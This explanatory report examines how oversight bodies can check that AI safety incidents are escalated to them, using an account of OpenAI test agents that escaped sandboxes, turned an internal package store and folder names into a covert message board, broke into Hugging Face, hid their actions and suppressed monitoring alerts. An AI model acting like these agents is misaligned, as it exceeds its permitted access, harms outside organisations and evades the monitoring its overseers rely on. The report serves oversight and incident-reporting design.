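# How oversight bodies can verify that AI safety incidents reach them

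## What does it mean to escalate an AI safety incident, and why is silence hard to interpret?

An AI safety incident is an event in which an AI system, or the people running it, caused harm, nearly caused harm, or broke a safety or security limit. Companies that build advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test their models and use them in daily internal work before releasing them to the public, so their own staff are usually the first to notice an incident. Escalation means passing an incident from the team that saw it to people with more authority or independence, such as a manager, a safety group, the board, or sometimes a government office.

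Some developers also answer to an oversight body, which is a committee, trust or authority that supervises safety practice but does not run development. It may have outside members, who are neither employees nor executives of the company. The body does not normally monitor the models itself, so it depends on what staff send it and needs a way to check whether they are sending everything.

### What counts as reportable

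Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of an incident as of July 2025. Their working definition covers harm events, which caused real-world damage, and near misses, which could have but did not. In other fields, most reports are of near misses. In one hospital study they cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

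An incident is reportable if a law, a company policy or an oversight body's own rule requires someone to pass it on to a named recipient. The same event can therefore be reportable to a board committee but not to a regulator. This is often true of near misses, so *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a comparison of countries, treats the existence of a legal reporting duty and the coverage of near misses as separate criteria.

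Vague rules let companies decide that nothing reportable happened. Wei and Heim describe car manufacturers who told the US road safety regulator that certain faults had nothing to do with safety; one of them later recalled vehicles for those faults. They also cite research on American data-breach laws that exempted encrypted data. Companies did not report breaches of encrypted data even when the thieves also took the encryption key. If the threshold for reporting is too low, however, useless reports can overwhelm the recipient.

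### One incident on its way up

In a hypothetical case, a developer is testing a coding agent, a model that can run commands by itself, inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The agent's instructions forbid internet access. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, it finds a proxy server that another team left open, uses it to reach a public website and downloads a file containing the answer to its task. The agent does no damage, but it has broken a security limit, and the developer's policy requires every such breach to be reported to the board's safety committee.

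Weeks before the event, engineers chose which test runs to log and which to monitor. If they left this run out, no one can learn of the event or escalate it.

Suppose a monitor does cover the run and raises an **alert**, a signal that something may be wrong, which no one has yet judged. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, reconstructed a typical arrangement from developers' public documents. One AI model reads the agent's session and flags what looks suspicious, a second filters and summarises the flags, and a small human team examines a minority of what remains. Software makes the early decisions, using thresholds that people chose. The filter can discard the flag on this agent as a duplicate, or the flag can wait in a queue. Carlucci and colleagues cite Anthropic's published figure of roughly thirty summaries reviewed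 by humans each week.

**Triage** is the first judgement of an alert. In this case an on-call engineer makes it, and she can close the alert, open a ticket or phone someone. She has a page of log lines and perhaps ten other alerts. Agents in security tests often behave oddly, so closing the alert as "expected behaviour" looks reasonable. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar judgement in June 2026. They traced an alert to agents using an improvised message board and decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Some of the company's agents later broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

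OpenAI has since tightened its rule. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a procedure in which the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Pausing does not itself escalate the incident, because a team could stop the run, fix the proxy and resume without telling anyone above it. OpenAI was separately developing triggers to define which behaviours staff must escalate.

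If the engineer opens a **ticket**, it gets an owner, perhaps a manager in the team that maintains the network, who sets its severity. The network team might then shut the proxy, write "misconfigured proxy, fixed" and close the ticket. The note is accurate but leaves out the agent. One team may also know something that the people handling the consequences do not. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know that the board existed.

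A ticket with a high enough severity goes to an internal **safety group**. At OpenAI this is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company who make recommendations to its leadership. In the invented case, the group has to decide whether the download reveals a problem with the model or only with a proxy. It can judge the matter minor, or put it off until an investigation ends and never return to it. OpenAI's published framework has a "fast track" for urgent risks, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company only 25% for its escalation procedures, because the fast track covers who processes an urgent report but not what anyone would then do about the risk.

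The **executives** choose whether to pause the testing programme and whether to tell the board. They may discuss the incident without writing anything down, or reduce it to half a sentence in a quarterly paper ("minor containment issues, resolved"). It may also be unclear whose job it is to tell the board. Carlucci and colleagues searched developers' published frameworks and enacted law for who is responsible for each safety task. They found nobody assigned responsibility for incident reporting or given the authority to pause or restrict a model. They acknowledge that companies may have assigned these roles without disclosing them.

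The **board committee** receives the quarterly paper. Its members decide whether to ask a question, and half a sentence gives them little reason to.

The next step is reporting to the regulator. The company's lawyers decide whether the event meets a legal definition, which may well exclude a breach that hurt nobody. Outsiders can see little of how companies handle this step. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found no public framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, although OpenAI said it had internal escalation thresholds and on-call rotas.

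Losses along this path compound. If people at each of the six hand-offs between the event and the board committee passed on 90% of the reportable incidents that reached them, independently of the others, the committee would hear of 0.9⁶, or about 53%. A regulator one step further on would hear of about 48%. These numbers are made up, and real chains are less regular, since a serious enough incident can skip several levels with one phone call. But half the incidents can go missing even if nobody in the chain is dishonest or especially careless.

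When an alert stops partway up the reporting chain, the reason is usually legitimate, since monitors raise false alarms and someone has to close them. An omitted escalation is a reportable incident that did not reach its required recipient, whatever the reason. The definition leaves out motive because the committee receives nothing whether an engineer was tired, a ticket was lost or an executive hid the incident. If the policy names the board committee as the recipient, an incident that reached only the chief executive still counts as an omitted escalation.

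### Completeness, accuracy and timeliness

Completeness means that a record is missing nothing that belongs in it. Accuracy means that the entries it does contain are correct. A paper that says the agent "attempted" to reach the internet is inaccurate, because the agent did reach it. Timeliness means that the record arrives soon enough to be useful. Even a faultless account of the download is of little use to the committee if it arrives after the company has released the model.

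The financial crisis that began in 2007 showed that banks' computer systems could not support the management of their risks, according to the Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation*. The committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, responded in January 2013 with principles that list accuracy, completeness and timeliness as separate requirements. Some banks still struggle to meet them. In its newsletter *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*, the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee, attributes this partly to fragmented responsibilities and inattentive senior managers.

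Faster reports tend to be less accurate, because people know least about an incident in the first hours after it. For serious incidents, Wei and Heim suggest requiring a short notice soon after discovery and a fuller report once the investigation is done.

Completeness is the hardest of these properties to check. A reviewer can test accuracy by comparing an entry with the evidence, but a missing incident leaves no entry to compare. England's National Health Service (NHS), for example, has detailed statistics about its records but cannot tell how many incidents are missing from them. Staff and others logged 804,069 patient safety incidents between January and March 2026, according to NHS England's *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)* (2026). The median delay between an incident and its record was 0 days, compared with 20 days under an older system, and 39,054 records had no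 incident date. These figures cover only recorded incidents, and NHS England says that its data do not give the definitive number of incidents.

### Reading a quiet quarter

A committee that hears of no incidents for three months may be looking at a safe quarter or at a broken channel. Write *N* for the number of reportable incidents in the quarter and *p* for the share that reaches the committee. The number of reports is then

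*R* = *N* × *p*

and the committee knows only *R*. A zero fits *N* = 0 and *p* = 0 equally well. A rise has the same defect. If reports go from four to eight, there may have been twice as many incidents, or there may have been ten both times while *p* went from 0.4 to 0.8.

How much a quarter with no reports should worry the committee depends on how many reports it had reason to expect. Suppose the members initially think there is a 10% chance that the channel is dead. If a working channel would bring an average of three reports a quarter, arriving at random, the probability of getting none is e⁻³, or about 5%. By Bayes' rule, one silent quarter should then raise their estimate that the channel is dead from 10% to about 69%. But if a working channel would bring an average of only one report every five quarters, it would be silent in 82% of quarters, and one silent quarter should raise their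 estimate only to 12%. Silence can therefore be evidence of a dead channel if the committee can estimate how many reports to expect from a source other than that channel. It may have little basis for that estimate when the AI system is of a new kind and the company changes how it tests every few months.

Hospitals have struggled for decades to tell whether few reports mean few incidents. Clinical incidents are under-reported worldwide, according to the literature review *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, and the English figures are hard to explain otherwise. In early 2026, English acute hospital trusts (groups of hospitals under one management) recorded between 9 and 124 incidents per 1,000 bed days. Only 573 of the country's 6,235 family-doctor practices recorded any incident at all, and it is unlikely that nothing went wrong for three months at the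 other 5,662. NHS England warns against reading a low rate as a sign of safety. By 2015, the hospital regulator was treating low reporting as a cause for concern, according to NHS England's *Patient safety incident reporting continues to improve*.

*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) compared incident reporting rates at English acute trusts in 2011 with death rates adjusted for how ill the patients were, and found essentially no correlation (−0.01). Trusts where more staff had told a national survey that they had recently seen an incident did not report significantly more. Reporting rates were higher where staff said that their trust encouraged reporting (a correlation of 0.26) and lower where they said that it punished the people involved (−0.18). These correlations are weak, and a survey is an indirect way to observe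 a hospital, but they fit the researchers' view that a reporting rate depends on both the true number of incidents and the willingness to report them. Howell and colleagues advised against using the rate to judge how safe a hospital is.

People can read a rise in reported incidents as more harm or as better reporting, depending on which they prefer. Full Fact's *NHS safety* (2014) recounts that when reports to the NHS system grew by 8.9% in a year, the *Daily Mail* told its readers that more patients were getting wrong diagnoses and wrong drugs. NHS England took the rise as a sign of better reporting. NHS England's explanation is probably the better one, given how fast the system was growing, but it was also convenient for the NHS, and the count alone could not show which was right. The same problem arises when an AI developer's executives tell the board that a jump in incidents reflects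 a healthier culture. The developer's own committee has only one company to look at, whereas a hospital regulator can at least compare some two hundred trusts and ask about the outliers.

### Independent members and independent information

The bodies that might receive a report differ in how independent they are of the people who write it. An internal safety group consists of employees who assess incidents and advise the executives. A board committee with outside members can question those executives with the board's authority. A separate trust, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, is a legal body outside the management chain with specific powers over the company. A government office can use its public authority to impose duties that the company did not choose.

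*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) says that a government recipient of reports needs secure handling of sensitive information, technical competence, the resources and legal power to act, and independence, meaning the motivation to act impartially. It discusses the recipient's knowledge separately, as an information deficit between industry and government.

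The same distinction applies inside a company. A body is independent in membership if its members do not work for the executives they oversee and lose nothing by contradicting them. It is independent in information if it can learn of an incident through a channel that those executives and their teams do not control. OpenAI describes the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board as providing independent oversight at board level. That description covers where the committee sits, but not how its members would learn of an alert that an engineer closed overnight.

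In the invented case, even a board committee made up entirely of outsiders with no stake in the company would know about the agent's download only from the half-sentence in the quarterly paper. An internal auditor on the company's payroll who was allowed to read the alert log and the closed tickets would have a better chance of finding it.

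## How have incidents failed to reach the people meant to oversee them?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face. Some OpenAI staff had seen the agents misbehaving more than six weeks earlier, but the leaders who handled a related security incident that month did not know what those colleagues had seen. Most of what outsiders know about these warnings comes from a technical report OpenAI published in August. OpenAI was describing its own failures while state governments were demanding answers from it, but it hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour separately.

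### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Many of the agents worked in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access. They installed software through Artifactory, OpenAI's internal store of software packages. Many of them logged in with the same shared credentials, so one agent could read a file that another had left there. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note asking others to upload it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day, and agents gradually came to use the store as a message board. OpenAI later found that agents had been writing files to the store since 20 April.

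On 26 May agents used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not identify the team or say whom, if anyone, it told. Some experiments were allowed to browse through a controlled cache, which may have made a forbidden connection look like a configuration mistake. But the team had seen agents from separate runs communicating and getting past a security limit.

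The next warning came a month later, after agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June. The following day a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program probes a network to see which connections are open. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop, and agents kept using their access until 4 July.

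The mistake in that advice is easier to see in hindsight, since a port sweep would not look strange in a hacking test. But the responders had found much more than a port sweep. The monitoring had worked, and they had correctly described what the agents were doing. They misjudged how serious it was, and their finding did not reach the leaders who needed it a week later.

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overwhelmed Artifactory, which stopped working. An alert the next day led staff to open a security incident. This time they found an unauthorised user account and plug-ins that could run commands, which showed that someone or something had gained administrator control of the store. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours after opening the incident. On 6 July OpenAI reported the vulnerability to JFrog, the company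 that makes Artifactory. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident detection and response.

Another company learned of the software flaw within about a day, while OpenAI's own incident leaders had not learned of the message board in almost six weeks. Security teams have an established routine of fixing software flaws and telling the vendor. OpenAI had no equally clear routine for agents that cooperate without permission, and it acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Its staff repaired the server as they would have after any break-in. On 8 July agents reached the internet again and built a new message board, this time by writing messages into folder names.

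The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI made the connection only after its agents attacked its own infrastructure. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from an internal store. OpenAI has since adopted a 30-minute rule that calls for a much faster pause.

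On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them after its own breach. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server while investigating. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, told Hugging Face, and made the incident public on 21 July.

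The response also included a small reporting failure. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the family of research models involved was shut down. On 29 July, OpenAI found and shut down one more checkpoint, a saved version of a model, from the same family. The report was wrong for several days, even though teams were by then reporting regularly to executives and everyone knew the matter was serious.

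OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also claims that its current monitoring, which examines the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That would improve detection, but staff investigated the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and let the run continue. An earlier page would have helped only if the people who received it had made a different decision.

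### What the board's committee knew

OpenAI's technical report does not give the date when the board's Safety and Security Committee first heard of the message board, the June alert or the July takeover of Artifactory. OpenAI does say that teams reported regularly to executives once it had identified the scope of the attack, and that the investigation and repairs were reviewed through its usual safety governance processes.

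The missing date makes it hard to say whether staff omitted a required escalation to the committee. OpenAI also does not say whether its incident plan required staff to tell the committee about agents communicating without permission. If no rule covered the message board in May, the team that saw it may have followed the procedure correctly and still not told the committee, in which case the fault would lie with the procedure.

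It is clearer that the incident leaders should have been told how the agents were using Artifactory, whatever the written rules required. Colleagues had worked this out on 27 June, and the incident leaders were handling the Artifactory takeover on 5 July.

### California's lawsuit

Soon after the attack, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) argued in a 4 August letter to OpenAI that the company had failed to confirm that its test environment was actually isolated. Fifteen states joined the coalition making demands of OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and they asked the company to protect employees from retaliation for reporting harmful conduct.

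California opened a formal investigation in September, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company and includes an invitation for anyone with information to come forward.

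On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, OpenAI Group, in San Francisco Superior Court. He accuses them of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, which California law defines as a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. He wants the court to order changes and impose financial penalties. No court has ruled on these allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

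Bonta's most important allegation for oversight is that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

It is unclear what kinds of incident the figure of 80 includes. In the complaint, Bonta refers to losses of control. In a public statement quoted in AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". His office has also called it one of at least 80 "cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Loading a forbidden web page and breaking into another company might both count as losses of control, but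 only the second is an attack. IBTimes UK cautions that the company itself reported these cases and that nobody has confirmed them as 80 separate cyberattacks.

If the number is right, OpenAI may have kept embarrassing incidents from the public. It may also have used a broader definition when it answered the attorney general than when it wrote for the public, or found more cases as it went back through old test runs. The public evidence does not show which of these happened. The gap also does not show that OpenAI's own overseers had not been told. Someone at the company had counted the incidents by the time it answered the attorney general, and the Safety and Security Committee may or may not have seen that count. To find out, an investigator would need a list of the incidents showing when each one happened, when staff first noticed it, and when each level above them heard about it.

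California says it has been unable to get that sort of detail. Bonta's office told reporters that OpenAI had not answered its "detailed questions" about the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The state's complaint says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, according to a passage The Vanguard USA takes from the news site CyberScoop.

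OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the company had not stonewalled, had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had identified no other incident as severe as the one involving Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). He also complained that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He has a point about other developers, since NPR notes that Anthropic and Meta have both said their own systems hacked into places they should not have. But similar incidents at other companies do not explain why OpenAI's public count was lower than the one it allegedly gave the state.

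Bonta also alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. NPR reports the accusation without describing the evidence for it. If it is true, other employees who saw what happened to them might keep quiet too, as some English hospital staff seem to do where they expect punishment. An oversight body therefore has reason to ask employees directly rather than rely on their managers' description of the culture.

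Another allegation is that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped, in the words of CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI's own report establishes that staff saw signs and did not stop the agents, but not that anyone understood the danger and chose to disregard it. The claim that OpenAI was not watching closely enough has stronger support. According to NPR, the company has admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important.

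Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor whom Myrow interviewed, expects that the case could produce a fuller account of what happened through discovery, the stage at which each side can demand documents from the other. A settlement before trial could keep much of that account private.

### Other cases in Australia, at Google and in India

In one incident in the complaint, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal in June 2026. The portal holds statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the incident in August and told the Australian government in September. The people who ran the portal had no warning for about the first two months because OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, and after that because OpenAI had not yet told them.

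OpenAI and California disagree about how much this incident matters. Myrow reports that OpenAI says nothing else was as severe as the Hugging Face attack, and that California cites the portal in reply. An oversight body can decide whether it should have been told without settling that disagreement. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint describes access to data that was not public. The portal's owner would want to know about such access even if the incident was much smaller than the Hugging Face attack.

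As in the Australian case, OpenAI learned late that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of two US government bodies, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. It found this through a review of its models' past behaviour and disclosed it in September, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

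In September 2026, after a press report, Google confirmed an incident that had happened in May. The public therefore learned of it from journalists, about four months later. Google's managers or board could have known about it within days and decided not to publish it, in which case the internal channel worked. When such a report appears, members of an oversight body can check whether they had already heard of the incident, without searching any records. If they had not, either someone failed to escalate it or the escalation rules have a gap.

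The oldest case dates from 2022, when Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with users of its Bing search engine in India without the approval of the Deployment Safety Board. This joint OpenAI and Microsoft board was supposed to review important new models before release. The New York Times reported the tests in 2024. Microsoft first denied that they had used the model, but later confirmed that they had and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

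OpenAI's board reportedly learned of the India test by accident. According to *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey's biography of OpenAI's chief executive, an employee stopped an independent director in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting and mentioned the test, which the executives had not brought up in the meeting. This is a journalist's reconstruction, and it leaves some doubt about who knew what. The executives may have known that Microsoft had skipped the review and kept this breach of a safety procedure from the directors, or the information may never have reached the executives, even though at least one employee thought it important enough to raise with a director.

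### Where the incidents stopped

An oversight body can check its reporting channel by comparing what staff recorded with what it received. A reviewer takes alerts, tickets and incident notes from the company's systems and checks whether each one that should have reached the oversight body did. This can catch only some of these failures, depending on where in the channel the report stopped.

| Where it stopped | Examples | Could a check on the channel have caught it? |
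|---|---|---|
| Nobody detected it | The first message-board notes in May; the Hugging Face break-in until 19–20 July; the Australian portal until August | No, because staff had made no record of the incident |
| Staff saw it but did not recognise what it was | Probably the team's observation in late May; the Artifactory takeover on 5 July | Sometimes, if staff wrote down what they saw and the reviewer read past the label |
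| Staff closed it, or let the activity continue, at triage | The alert of 27 June | Yes, if the reviewer looked at alerts that staff had decided not to escalate |
| Managers held it back | Possibly the India test | Yes, if the reviewer could see records or talk to staff without going through those managers |
| Someone passed it on late | The Australian portal between August and September; possibly Google's May incident | Yes, by comparing dates, though perhaps after the harm |

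Incidents that nobody detected are the hardest for an oversight body to find. If no monitor raised an alert and no employee wrote anything down, comparing the company's incident records with the committee's papers won't reveal the incident, because it is missing from both. The problem would be worse if agents could interfere with the alerts. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California's complaint cites an OpenAI finding, published in October, that agents in use inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A reviewer who starts from the list of alerts would never see one that an agent had suppressed, so someone has to search the underlying activity logs, which must be stored where agents cannot tamper with them.

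When staff see an incident but do not recognise it, they may record it under a misleading name. On 5 July the responders were dealing with what looked like a compromised server. A reviewer who checked whether OpenAI had handled a compromised server properly would have found a quick repair and a prompt report to the vendor. To find that staff had failed to escalate the incident, the reviewer would have had to ask who or what had compromised the server and connect the answer with what other staff had found on 27 June.

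The late-May observation is harder to classify because OpenAI does not say what happened after the team saw it. The team may not have understood its importance, or may have told a manager who took no action. The remedy depends on which happened, since training would help a team that did not recognise the danger but would do little about a manager who did not act. An investigator would have to ask team members what they did next.

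A check on the reporting channel was best placed to catch the alert of 27 June. A monitor had raised the alert, and responders had investigated it and correctly described the message board. A reviewer could have read the finding and asked why nobody had told the incident leaders, without discovering anything new about the agents. But the reviewer would still have needed a rule that unauthorised communication between agents must be reported. Without one, the on-call staff could have answered that they had judged the alert and closed it, as their job required.

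No public evidence shows that managers at OpenAI deliberately held back the warnings before the Hugging Face attack. The India test comes closest to deliberate withholding, but whether it qualifies depends on what the executives knew. Checking the tickets might not have helped in that case, because a manager who wants to keep something from the board can make sure no one files a ticket about it. But Microsoft could not run the test without leaving traces in its own systems. Anyone who compared the models in use with those the safety board had approved would have found one that it had not.

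A reviewer can easily detect a late report by comparing the date when staff learned of an incident with the date when the recipient did, but it is difficult to do this in time. If an oversight body had reviewed OpenAI's alerts at the end of every quarter, a reviewer who started work on 1 July would have had ten days to find the 27 June alert before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If the same alert had come in early April, nobody would have reviewed it for almost three months.

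## What must be reported, to whom, and can the recipient check it?

A reviewer who finds an alert that nobody passed on can call it an omitted escalation only if a rule required someone to do so. Governments have begun to write such rules for AI developers, and some developers have added their own. Most of these rules require a company to report but give the recipient few ways to find out when it hasn't.

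The United States has no federal law specifically for developers of advanced AI. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. General laws cover some cases. Companies listed on a stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. A bill in Congress would require AI companies to report attempts by their models to evade human oversight.

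### Laws in California, New York and the European Union

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as similar to California's law and inspired by it.

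The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how they can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the code's safety and security chapter. Meta declined, so it has to satisfy the European Commission by other means. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, describes the Californian and European duties in detail.

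| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a company must report | Death or injury from loss of control of a model, or from unauthorised access to its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to get round controls | Critical safety incidents, with key definitions close to California's | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach; a death; serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment |
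| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office |
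| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to look behind a report | No systematic means of checking compliance | The office can make rules | The office can request information and access to models |

New York's governor signed the final text on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a notice from the law firm Wiley, explains that the amendment aligned some key definitions with California's but kept New York's much shorter deadline. The penalties in the table come from Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), published after the governor and legislators reached a deal in December 2025. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE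 Act)*, developers will send their reports to the new financial services office instead of the attorney general, who will still enforce the law.

California's 15-day reporting period begins when the company discovers a critical safety incident, so a slow investigation delays the deadline. If an alert goes unreviewed for two months, the 15 days have not begun. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), the New York deal also covers incidents that a company reasonably believes have occurred, whereas California requires a report only when one definitely has. In New York, the facts in the unreviewed alert might already be enough to support a reasonable belief.

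The Hugging Face attack shows how little the length of a deadline can matter. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Counting from that date, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 23 July, a five-day deadline on 25 July and a 15-day deadline on 4 August. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, and would have met all three deadlines if it had sent the authorities the same information that day. None of them would have produced a report while the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, because OpenAI did not yet know they were there.

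The fines also differ in who has to pay them. SB 53 requires every frontier developer, defined as one that has trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, to report critical safety incidents, but it fines only large frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. For a company just above that line, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue, while the European maximum is at least 3%. A company might prefer risking the Californian fine to the publicity from reporting a serious incident.

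### A break-in that injures nobody

Suppose a developer is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model. The model escapes from its sandbox, uses a stolen password to enter another company's servers and copies some files. Nobody is hurt, and the other company spends $200,000 on repairs.

Most of California's definition does not fit this event. Loss of control and unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) count only if they cause death or bodily injury, and this agent did not touch any weights. The provision on catastrophic risk concerns much greater harm, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists a model's evasion of its developer's control as one route to such a catastrophe, but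 evasion alone is not enough to meet that provision.

The provision on deception requires no injury. A company must report a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit deception and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The company might have to report the agent if it disguised its traffic so that a monitor would ignore it, but the provision wouldn't apply if the agent simply left through a port that someone had forgotten to close, because that involves no deception.

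California said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blamed the governor's decision to veto his earlier bill, SB 1047, and sign a narrower law.

The deception provision supports the best argument that the attack had to be reported. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the agent that breached Hugging Face attempted to hide its actions. It did so during a hacking test, which was not obviously designed to make a model deceive its developer. The argument also requires showing a materially increased catastrophic risk. The ability to break into another company without human help seems relevant, but reasonable lawyers could disagree about whether it is sufficient.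 A company that followed the state's public position would probably have little to fear if it did not report a similar attack.

The answer will probably be much the same in New York once the law takes effect, because the state borrowed key definitions from California. The new office's rules might settle how the deception provision applies to tests like this one.

The Hugging Face break-in looks more like a reportable incident in Europe, where the Code of Practice gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one is hurt. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their developer places them on the market. OpenAI attributes the break-in mainly to an internal-only research model, so a developer in its position could argue that the European duty did not apply.

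The Commission could reply that its guidelines provide for oversight throughout a model's life. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the Californian and European rules, also accepts that it covers some internal uses, where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. If a released model had carried out the break-in, the developer's case would be much weaker.

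Whether other laws require a report depends on what the agent copied. If the files contained certain kinds of personal information, the company whose servers the agent entered would usually have to notify the people concerned. The authorities might then learn of the incident from that company, even if the developer did not report it. If the files contained only software, and neither company was listed on a stock exchange, US law might not require anyone to report the incident.

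### Incidents that drop out of the count

California says OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 losses of control, and OpenAI maintains that the Hugging Face attack was the worst of them. If it was, and if it fell below SB 53's threshold, as California's position implies, then most of the others probably did too, except for any that involved the kind of deception the law describes.

In the formula *R* = *N* × *p*, the number of reportable incidents *N* depends on the legal definition. OpenAI could have lost control of its agents 80 times and still had nothing to report to the Office of Emergency Services, if none of those incidents met the definition. Even with a perfect reporting share *p*, the office would know no more than if the reporting channel were broken.

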